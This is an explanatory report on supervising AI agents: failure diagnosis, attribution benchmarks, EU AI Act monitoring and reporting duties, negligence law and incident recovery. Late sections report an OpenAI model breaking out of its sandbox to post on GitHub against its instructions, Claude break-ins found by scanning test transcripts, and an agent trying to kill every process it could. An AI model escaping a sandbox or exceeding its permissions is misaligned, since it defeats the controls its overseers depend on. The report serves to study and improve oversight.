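If the clerk has only ten hours a month, they can't do the checking that the first row requires. Level 4 would make the shortage worse, since approving all 10,000 payments would take 333 hours. The company could limit the agent to 4,800 routine payments a month, which ten hours of checking would cover, or introduce the delay and let the agent handle all 10,000.

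T is an average, so some faults will cost more. With the checks in the first row, about 13% of repeating faults would affect more than 40 payments and cost over $40,000. A company that couldn't survive such a loss would need to check more payments than the rule requires.

For the large payments, the expected loss depends on the share of faulty payments the approver catches. If one payment in 1,000 is faulty, the company can expect 0.6 faulty ones a year. An approver who catches 80% of them lets through an average loss of $6,000 a year, while one who catches 13.6% lets through about $26,000. If the company will accept only $10,000, the second approver isn't good enough for level 4. The clerk would then have to copy the account number from the original invoice and leave the rest of the preparation to the agent, which is roughly level 2. If tests with planted errors showed that the loss was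 still too high, the company should not use the agent for large payments.

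## Tracing a symptom to its cause

A clerk who finds a misdirected payment knows that something went wrong but not what to fix. Diagnosis means working back from the symptom to the fault that caused it. An operator who skips diagnosis may correct one payment while the agent keeps making the same mistake. Or they may change a part that wasn't at fault, as Knight Capital did when it removed the new code from seven servers that were working correctly.

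### The steps of a diagnosis

Diagnosing an agent's failure takes roughly six steps:

1. Preserve the state and the records. Before anyone restarts or repairs the agent, the operator copies its instructions, memory, logs and data to a place the agent can't reach, and notes the versions of the model and tools.
2. Rebuild the sequence of actions. For each step that matters, the investigator works out what information the agent received, what it did with it, and which later steps used the result.
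3. List rival causes. The fault might be in the model, its instructions, a tool, the data, the agent's permissions, another agent, or the request a person made.
4. Find an observation that separates the rivals, meaning a fact that would differ depending on which cause is the real one.
5. Reproduce the failure by running the agent again from the preserved state.
6. Change one factor and rerun. If the failure stops, and comes back when the investigator undoes the change, that factor is probably a cause.

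Researchers have automated parts of this procedure. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do geographic tasks, uses software to propose several causes for each failure, with evidence from the run and from geographic records. The software then reviews these causes and chooses the main one. *DoVer* (2025) automates the rerun. It turns a suspected cause into an edit, replays the run with the edit at the suspected step, and checks whether the agents succeed or at least get further.

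Rebuilding the sequence can sometimes rule out several causes. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in two rankings and answered five instead of six. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer* and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film just below it. The wrong count followed at step 19. The search tool and the data were fine, so the error arose at step 16. The log doesn't show why the agent skipped a row, so someone would still have to experiment to find out how to prevent the error.

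### One wrong total with three possible causes

Suppose the payment agent reports that the company paid its suppliers $412,000 in March. The bank statement lists 199 payments and one refund of $6,000, which come to $400,000 once the refund is subtracted. Each of these faults would make the report exactly $12,000 too high:

- The agent's data file lists one $12,000 payment twice.
- The tool that imports the bank's records drops minus signs, so the agent adds the $6,000 refund instead of subtracting it.
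- The manager asked for "March invoices", and the agent included a $12,000 invoice dated 31 March that the company paid in April.

The report looks the same in all three cases, so the investigator has to open the list of items that the agent added up.

| Cause | Items in the list | What the list shows | Change to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate in the data | 201 | The same invoice number twice | Delete the second copy |
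| Tool that drops minus signs | 200 | The refund as a payment | Restore the minus sign |
| Ambiguous request | 201 | An invoice missing from the March statement | Ask for payments made in March |

An investigator can distinguish the faulty tool from the other two causes by checking the number of items, and the duplicate from the ambiguous request by searching for repeated invoice numbers. The investigator then corrects the suspected cause and reruns the report. If deleting the duplicate lowers the total to $400,000, and restoring it raises the total to $412,000 again, the duplicate is the cause.

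Some changes would fix the total without identifying the cause of the error. If the investigator told the agent to check its total against the bank statement, the agent would probably report $400,000 whatever the cause. If the cause were a tool that drops minus signs, that tool would keep corrupting every other report that uses it.

The duplicate also has a cause. Perhaps a supplier emailed the invoice twice and nobody had told the agent to check for repeats. How far back to trace the causes depends on what the operator can change. A rule against repeated invoice numbers would prevent many more errors than deleting one row.

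### Why autonomy makes this harder

The longer an agent works without a person, the more steps there are to search for the cause of a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks such as coding, travel planning and using websites. Annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps followed the marked step, and in 28%, more than 100 did.

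In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as the price of a two-night stay. This made the lodging total wrong, and the agents kept it through later planning and repeated checks. They did correct a separate error in the budget for food and activities, which could have led a reader to think the figures had been checked. A user working alongside the agents might have questioned the room price when it first appeared, but an observer would have to find the error afterwards, among steps that all repeat the same wrong number.

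The decisive error in a failed run is not always near the start of the log, so investigators can't always begin there. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors tend to come early in *Who&When*, an older collection of failed runs. But *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that in its own 486 runs they often came in the middle or later.

In a team of agents, the one that delivers a wrong answer may only be passing on another agent's mistake. *CoLFA* (2026) examined decisive errors that were decisions by an agent. A different agent from the one that produced the output made 65.3% of these errors in the multi-agent runs from *LongRCA Bench* and 36.8% in the hand-built part of *Who&When*.

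Reruns are also less informative when an agent behaves differently each time. If a failure occurs in 30% of runs, one clean run after a change is weak evidence that the change had an effect, because there was a 70% chance of a clean run anyway. The investigator would need nine clean runs in a row to bring the probability of getting them by chance below 5%. For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the investigator would need 59.

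*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a partial solution. Its software restarts the agents but feeds them the recorded results of every model and tool call up to a chosen step, so they reach that step in the same state as before. It then applies the change and lets them continue live. Everything after the change can still vary, so the investigator may need several runs, but they all start from the same point. The method works only if someone saved the results of the original calls.

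The agent can also explain its own failure. Its explanation may suggest a cause to test, but an agent that misreports its work could also misreport why it failed.

### How well software finds the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced automated failure attribution as a research problem. Its *Who&When* dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and sometimes visiting the websites the agents had used. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

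GPT-4o then read the logs in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for choosing a step at random. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to 0%.

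By 2026 the results were much better on some datasets. Deng and colleagues map which steps used the results of earlier ones, and a language model then follows suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that learns from labelled failures, without a language model, which words and fragments of text distinguish the decisive step from others in the same run. RCTA, the method in *LongRCA Bench*, shortlists suspicious steps and compares them with the instructions the agents received, to judge whether an error was new or inherited.

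| Dataset | Origin of the failures | Method | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who&When*, 184 runs | Ordinary work | GPT-4o, best result on each measure (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Who&When*, 184 runs | Ordinary work | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| *Who&When Pro*, 300 runs | Planted errors | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| *Who&When Pro*, 6,257 runs | Planted errors | RecordRoute | 85.1% | 90.9% |
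| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Ordinary work | RecordRoute | Not tested | 27.1% |
| *LongRCA Bench*, 1,140 runs | Ordinary work | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The two highest step scores come from *Who&When Pro*. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The answer key is unusually reliable because each inserted error is known to have changed the outcome.

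However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The runs average only 7.5 steps, and always naming the last step would give the right answer in 49% of those that *RecordRoute* used. Its program still scored 87% after Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words in the logs. It's hard to see how a program could recognise a factual or logical mistake without those words, so it may have learned how planted errors tend to look. The benchmark also contained leftover data that revealed where the errors were, which *BLADE* (2026) had to remove.

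RecordRoute's accuracy also depends on its training data. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks absent from that data, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than always naming the last step. A company with a new agent and no labelled failures to train on would be in the same position.

The results on long, natural failures are probably closer to what operators will get. RCTA's 51.1% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent is only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the agent most often responsible in each type of task. A stronger model didn't help much. On a 200-run sample, the best step accuracy with any of five models was 31.5%, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it was 30%.

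### Disagreement about the right answer

Low accuracy may partly reflect unreliable human labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had more than one person label 294 of their runs. Pairs of annotators chose the same agent 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed cases that stayed ambiguous, so the final labels should be better than any single annotator's. Even so, 40.3% is a more sensible benchmark for RCTA's 24.1% than 100% is.

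One reason for disagreement is that a failed run often contains many errors, and someone has to decide which of them mattered. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions the TRAIL dataset, in which people found 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run.

The benchmarks also differ on which point in a run they identify as the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the error's origin, the earliest point at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. It notes that this may not be the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. TraceElephant, the dataset from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), marks the point at which failure became inevitable. In the Northgate case, the origin is the merge on 3 March, but the failure became inevitable only when the agent sent the money on 6 March, because a clerk could have corrected the account number before then.

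The company needs to fix the rule that matches suppliers by name. That rule was in place before the run began, so neither date identifies it. A method that must pick a step from the log can identify the merge, but a person must then ask why the agent merged the records.

Imperfect attribution can still be useful. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, although they were often wrong about individual failures. An operator with dozens of failures could count how many are attributed to each agent to decide which to examine first. A shortlist of likely steps also helps. On 126 natural failures from *Who&When*, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37% of the time, but the correct step was among its top three 78% of the time. These runs had only about nine steps each, so three random guesses would have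 included the correct step 35% of the time.

Deng and colleagues tested whether diagnoses lead to better work by feeding their own into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. This improvement is better evidence of practical value than agreement with an annotator.

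### Taxonomies of failure

A taxonomy can help an investigator think of rival causes. MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, draws on more than 1,600 records of runs to sort the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST shows that poor system design and coordination breakdowns do as much harm as individual models' errors. Going through such a list could prompt someone who had blamed the model for the Northgate payment to check whether one agent had failed to pass on the registration number.

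A category helps only if different people apply it the same way. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. *TRAJDEBUG* distinguishes errors that conflict with the task from errors that conflict with what happened earlier in the run, and had three annotators examine each failure. Their kappa for which step contained the critical error was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120. Both the extra length and the code itself may have made agreement harder. Annotators who agreed on the step could still have disagreed about the kind of error, which these figures don't measure.

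Software locates errors more reliably than it classifies them. On the planted errors, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time but named the right kind of error only 41.0% of the time.

### Psychiatric labels as a diagnostic tool

Watson and Hessami offer the 32 disorders in *Psychopathia Machinalis* as a diagnostic vocabulary. To test whether people use it consistently, they had twelve colleagues with varying knowledge of AI read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and choose one of three listed disorders for each. On average, 83.8% chose the most common answer. Agreement between one pair of self-described experts, measured by kappa, was 0.70.

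The design makes agreement look stronger than it was, because agreement was measured against the most common answer among the same raters. If all 12 raters had guessed at random among the three options, about 48% would have matched that answer on average. If one option was so implausible that they guessed between the other two, about 61% would have matched.

Choosing among three disorders is also much easier than choosing among 32, and some descriptions used almost the same words as the answer. One included the conclusion that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of its three options was explained as "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another described a chatbot "expressing fear of deletion", and one option was "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". Raters could agree on these cases by matching the words, without understanding the categories.

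The kappa is also uncertain. A quarter of the 12 raters called themselves experts, so there were three possible pairs of experts, but the paper reports agreement for only one pair. If those two experts had a one-in-three chance of agreeing by luck, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on about 16 of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.95. Watson and Hessami call the study preliminary and say the categories need extensive testing.

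Even perfect agreement on a label would not establish a cause. For Knight Capital's trading loss, one of the 20 cases, the raters had to choose between seeing false patterns, output that degrades into self-amplifying chaos, and pursuing the opposite of one's goals. They had no option for an ordinary software fault. "Self-amplifying chaos" fairly describes a router that sent millions of unwanted orders, but even if all 12 raters had chosen it, the label would not have helped them find the server that the technician had missed.

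Everyone might agree to call the wrong total "Synthetic Confabulation", the catalogue's name for plausible falsehoods that a system states with confidence. The cause could still be a duplicate, a missing minus sign or an ambiguous request, and each needs a different repair.

A better test would give raters complete logs, all 32 labels and the option "none of these", and compare their choices with causes that investigators had confirmed by rerunning the system. If most cases with a given label had the same cause, engineers could use that label to decide where to look. Without such evidence, the labels are better suited to describing symptoms and suggesting causes to test.

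## Legal duties to monitor, investigate and report

The law may require an operator that has found the cause of a failure to tell a regulator, and may also require someone to look for failures that nobody has reported. The European Union's AI Act imposes both duties. Its reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that supervises its system badly may have little to report. Whether the company faces consequences for this depends on how strong the separate duty to look for failures is.

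### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Most of the duties to monitor and report apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include some regulated products, such as certain medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment. An agent that pays suppliers probably doesn't qualify as high-risk, so the company that paid the wrong Northgate might not owe anyone a report under the Act.

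Suppose an employer screens job applications with an agent it bought from a software firm. The agent marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, so it rejects many women who took time off to raise children, though neither company intended this.

The software firm must make such a fault detectable. Under Article 12, the agent must be able to log events automatically, and under Article 14, the firm must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively.

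*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions for use and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the national regulator (the market surveillance authority).

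Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the software firm must also keep monitoring the agent after selling it, by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes how the agent interacts with other AI systems, which matters for faults that don't show in any single agent's output. This provision is the closest the Act comes to requiring active supervision.

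The duty to report covers serious incidents. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* quotes the definition. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
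- serious harm to property or the environment

The job agent's rejections would probably count if they broke EU rules against sex discrimination.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than the deadlines in the table. A provider without all the facts can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. This rule preserves evidence without making the provider wait for permission.

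| Actor | Trigger | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Using the system | Monitor it as the provider instructs; keep logs | Throughout use; logs for at least six months |
| Deployer | Reason to consider that use may present a risk | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority; suspend use | Without undue delay |
| Deployer | Has identified a serious incident | Tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
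| Provider | Having the system on the market | Collect and analyse performance data | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Provider | Awareness of a serious incident | Report to the authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |
| Provider | Having reported | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault | Without delay |
| Authority | Receiving the report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |

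Article 73 requires providers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, providers in such sectors report other incidents under the sector's own rules. If COBIx, the tool that examines bowel biopsies, missed a disease, its maker would therefore follow the reporting rules in medical-device law.

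None of these three articles requires anyone to tell the people harmed by an incident about it. Unless another law does, those people could wait a long time to find out, as the Australian government did with its Medicare portal. However, the employer must tell applicants beforehand that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, so a rejected applicant may at least think to question the decision.

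### Application dates after the Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 12, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

It is less clear when providers must start monitoring their systems and reporting incidents. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which delays only three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The monitoring and reporting duties are in Chapter IX (Articles 72 and 73), and the general date for the rest of the Act is 2 August 2026. Read on its own, the timetable would mean that these duties already apply.

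But the rules that the EU postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also amended Article 111, so that when Chapter III takes effect, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale in 2026 will already be on the market by then. The duties in Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, 2 September 2027, fits this reading.

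The exemption could last well beyond 2027. If the software firm starts selling its job agent in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling it without taking on the new duties. But agents tend to change often, and lawyers may argue about whether a new underlying language model is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

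For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, including ones that reflect Articles 72 and 73. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The awareness trigger

Suppose the employer notices the pattern of rejections after 200 days and tells the software firm the same day. If the firm takes the full 15 days allowed to report it, the authority would receive the report on day 215. Cutting the deadline to two days would save 13 days, while a monthly audit that caught the pattern on day 30 would save 170.

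The Commission describes incident reporting as an early warning system, but nobody can report an incident until they notice it. Comparing companies by their reports could also mislead a regulator, because an employer that finds most of its incidents will appear to have a more dangerous system than one that finds few.

Article 73 is ambiguous about when the reporting period starts. It refers to the date when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This might mean that the deployer's knowledge can start the period, which would leave the provider little time if the deployer is slow to pass on the news. Or it might cover only cases in which the deployer reports in the provider's place, as it must if it can't reach the provider. The article also doesn't specify whose knowledge inside a company counts. At Knight Capital, 97 emails reached staff before the market opened,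 and at OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response understood its significance.

Article 26 has an equally narrow trigger for serious incidents, which the deployer must have "identified", but a broader one for suspending use. A court might well find that a company had reason to consider a system risky because of evidence in its files, even if nobody had read it. The trigger for suspension also doesn't require harm to have happened, unlike the definition of a serious incident. If a safety filter blocks an agent's dangerous command, the deployer may have nothing to report under Article 73 but still have reason to suspend the agent.

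The separate duty to monitor is much weaker for deployers than for providers. The employer has to monitor on the basis of the instructions for use. If those instructions require it to read a weekly summary that doesn't break down rejections by sex, it can follow them and never see the fault.

The software firm can't limit itself in that way, because its duty under Article 72 doesn't depend on first becoming aware of a problem. Its monitoring has to let it evaluate whether the agent still complies with the Act's requirements, so tracking crashes and response times would probably not be enough. The EU has made a breach of any applicable provision punishable by a fine for the systems that its AI Office supervises. The Office could therefore act against a provider that failed to monitor, even if nobody had reported an incident.

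Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risks, but it doesn't fix how many cases a provider must check or what share of faults it must catch. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, on the grounds that providers needed flexibility. The template in the Commission's guidance will be voluntary. Providers may also struggle to get the data they need, since deployers may hold most of the evidence of how a system performs.

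Regulators can ask for evidence that supervision happens. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It lists better evidence, including the name of the reviewer, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Such evidence would show that a company has a procedure, but not how many faults the reviewer catches.

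Logs may also be deleted before anyone needs them. Suppose the payment company kept its logs for six months, the minimum Article 26 sets for high-risk systems, and its clerk checked 5% of payments and caught 80% of the faults in those. The Northgate fault affects one payment a month, so the clerk has a 4% chance of catching it each month. After six payments, when the log entry for the merge would be due for deletion, there is a 78% chance (0.96⁶) that the clerk would still have missed the fault. Article 26 also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which might be several years for a fault this infrequent.

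American reporting rules are more specialised. Federal regulators have required crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern incidents at developers of the most capable AI models. Companies are probably more likely to learn of crashes, because a crash usually leaves damage and another party who complains. When a developer's AI agent reads someone else's data, there may be no damage or complaint to alert the developer.

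### Who takes the blame

A person who has a duty to supervise but no realistic chance of fulfilling it can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame. Passi and Singh give an example of a company putting users in this role. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could approve important actions and stop tasks. That assurance assumes users can tell when to step in.

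Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, discusses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin attributes the driver's inattention to the difficulty of monitoring a system that usually works.

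That explanation may be too generous. The driver was streaming a television show, which goes well beyond the gradual loss of attention that vigilance studies measure. Htin's example of social workers who use predictive software is more convincing. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

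Courts could assign blame more fairly by considering each of the four steps by which a symptom reaches a person. In the earlier worked example, even an observer with perfect attention and understanding would have missed more than 90% of the payment agent's faults, because so few symptoms were presented. A court that considered only whether the observer was careless would overlook the people who decided what to record and display.

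Htin argues that regulators who require a task people can't reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". This overstates the problem under the EU AI Act. Article 26 requires deployers to give supervisors training, authority and support, so an employer that assigns an untrained clerk to the job is at fault. Negligence law also generally requires reasonable care rather than perfect results.

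### Negligence and the division of duties

Negligence law doesn't have an awareness trigger in the way that reporting duties do. A company can be liable for harm it didn't know about if reasonable care would have prevented it. American courts often express this with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The precaution may prevent only some of the harm, so P is best taken as the reduction in probability that it would bring.

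Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury to an outsider, an expected loss of $10,000. A human approver who costs $5,000 a year and catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a planted command, would prevent $1,360 of expected loss, so omitting the approver would not be negligent by this formula. An automatic check that cost the same and caught 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did with the planted commands, would prevent $8,900, so omitting it would be negligent. Under the formula, negligence therefore depends on how much loss the supervision would prevent relative to its cost, not on whether a person does the supervising.

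Htin objects that courts often can't work out B, the burden of a precaution, for AI. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, doctors can't verify each finding, so the burden of requiring them to do so is effectively infinite. But that applies only to this one precaution. The hospital could compare the tool's findings with later biopsies, or test the tool on scans with known diagnoses, and the burden of either is easy enough to estimate.

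Courts and companies also need to estimate P, and their estimate depends on how many accidents operators discover and report. If that is only one in four, a company that relied on the official record would estimate the risk at 0.25% and the automatic check's benefit at $2,225. The $5,000 check would then look unreasonable. An awareness trigger can therefore lower the apparent standard of care. Htin proposes that deployers report major failures and near misses to a central database, but this would help only with the harms they notice.

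Htin would divide the other duties between deployers and developers. A deployer would have to design the supervisor's job around what people can do. In a court, for example, the software might require judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, and to reconcile the two if they differ. The deployer would also have to train supervisors on how the system fails as well as how to use it.

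A developer would be presumed negligent if its system caused harm that nobody could explain. It could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Htin reports that Texas already protects developers that comply with this framework. This protection gives companies certainty, but it rewards them for following a process, and a developer could document every step and still sell an agent whose faults its users can't see.

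The economic argument for giving developers more of the work is that they can often prevent harm more cheaply. For example, an alert for duplicate supplier names might cost a developer $50,000, while manual checks by 500 customers at $2,000 each would cost $1 million. But some faults can be spotted only with local knowledge that the developer lacks, such as which Northgate the company meant to pay.

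Passi and Singh also divide responsibility between builders and deployers. They want builders to make it easier for users to connect an agent's output to the steps behind it. They want deployers to secure access to incident records, arrange independent reviews, and give supervisors the time and authority to act. The right to see records is especially useful for a deployer, which might otherwise be unable to investigate a fault in a product it bought.

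### The case against heavier duties

Heavier duties cost money even when they uncover no problems. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than it expected. It also relaxed the requirement for companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because the rule was hard on smaller companies. Companies must now support that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to competent people once Article 26 applies, so the change mainly affects the supervision of agents that aren't classed as high-risk.

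Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, would remove the need to prove what the company should have noticed. Htin argues that it would burden innovation and could stifle open-source development by making developers pay for misuse they couldn't foresee. Htin also argues that negligence suits systems that change after sale, because it can impose a continuing duty to monitor. But strict liability gives a company a financial reason to find faults early, even if no regulator tells it how many cases to check. That incentive fails if victims never learn that they were harmed.

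Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law, the law of compensation for harm, needs to be refined but not replaced. He contends that AI systems mostly resemble other products, and that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where they may not know whether better treatment would have saved a patient. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument is a good answer to the claim that AI makes causation impossible to prove, but it is less help to the rejected job applicants, because they can't sue over a fault they don't know about.

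Broader reporting duties could also overwhelm the authorities. If every blocked command counted as a near miss, a few busy agents could generate thousands of reports, and officials might start to ignore them. Heavy penalties for reported incidents would give companies another reason not to look for them. These objections apply much less to a duty to measure how well supervision works. A regulator could require the software firm to plant 100 known faults a year in test applications and disclose how many its monitoring caught. The regulator would receive one figure a year for each system, and a company could not improve its figure by monitoring less.

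## Stopping, undoing and returning to service

An operator that has found a fault, and told whoever it must, may still have an agent running that repeats the mistake every day. Recovery takes roughly six steps, which for the company that paid the wrong Northgate would look like this:

1. Stop the agent or narrow its powers. The company withdraws its permission to send payments but lets it go on reading invoices.
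2. Reach a safe state, a condition in which the system can stay without causing further harm. Payments that the agent has prepared but not sent wait in a queue.
3. Contain effects that are already spreading. The company asks the bank to recall the money and warns anyone who has copied the supplier file.
4. Restore the damaged records. The clerk separates the two suppliers again, using a backup from before 3 March, and pays the first Northgate.
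5. Verify the repair. The clerk gives the agent test invoices from suppliers that share a name.
6. Return autonomy in stages, with a test that the agent must pass before each one.

The company should copy the logs before the fourth step, because restoring a backup can erase the evidence that a diagnosis needs.

### Effects that have already spread

Containment can come too late to prevent some effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was trying to beat a public record for training a small language model in few steps, and it was told to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. But the benchmark's rules call for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment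 it ran in) so that it could submit there.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission. Removing the post kept it from new readers but could not undo what other participants had already learned from it. Six later record entries cite the technique, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

An operator also has to find out whether the same fault has done damage elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that Anthropic did not identify until August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude found no other case as serious among them. The second scan was far more thorough, but the reviewer came from the same family as the models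 under suspicion and may share some of their blind spots.

### When stopping does harm

Turning a system off can cause damage. A car that halts in the fast lane may cause a collision. If the payment agent stops after sending money but before marking the invoice as paid, whoever takes over may pay the invoice again. The safe state therefore depends on what the system was doing. A system that has to find a safe state by itself needs information about what has just happened to it.

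A robotaxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got this wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to Cruise's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent reported that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software never classified them as belonging to a person. It added that an attentive human driver would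 have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions. The car carried out this manoeuvre, but selected it because of a false diagnosis. Automatic recovery can't be more reliable than the automatic diagnosis that selects it.

If the diagnosis is uncertain, it helps to compare the worst results of each action. Suppose leaving the car in its lane does 1 unit of harm on average, while moving it does 1,000 if someone is underneath and none otherwise. Moving the car is then right only if the chance of a person underneath is below one in 1,000. If the car has just hit something it can't identify, the estimated chance should probably be higher than that.

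Cruise changed the software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that without the change a similar crash might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so road testing could hardly show that the repair worked. Even at the higher rate, Cruise would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Replaying the crash in simulation is much quicker, but it tests only the circumstances that engineers think to include. In 2024 Cruise returned to the road in stages, first with people driving and then with safety drivers supervising the software, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

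AI agents can make the same kind of mistake on a computer. In one of OpenAI's tests of its long-horizon model, stuck processes made every command hang. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

### Handing control to a person

If a system can't reach a safe state alone, the usual fallback is to hand control to a person. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to first respond to the car's request to take over. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task.

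Most of these studies put drivers in urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take over a simulated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave many of the slower drivers unready.

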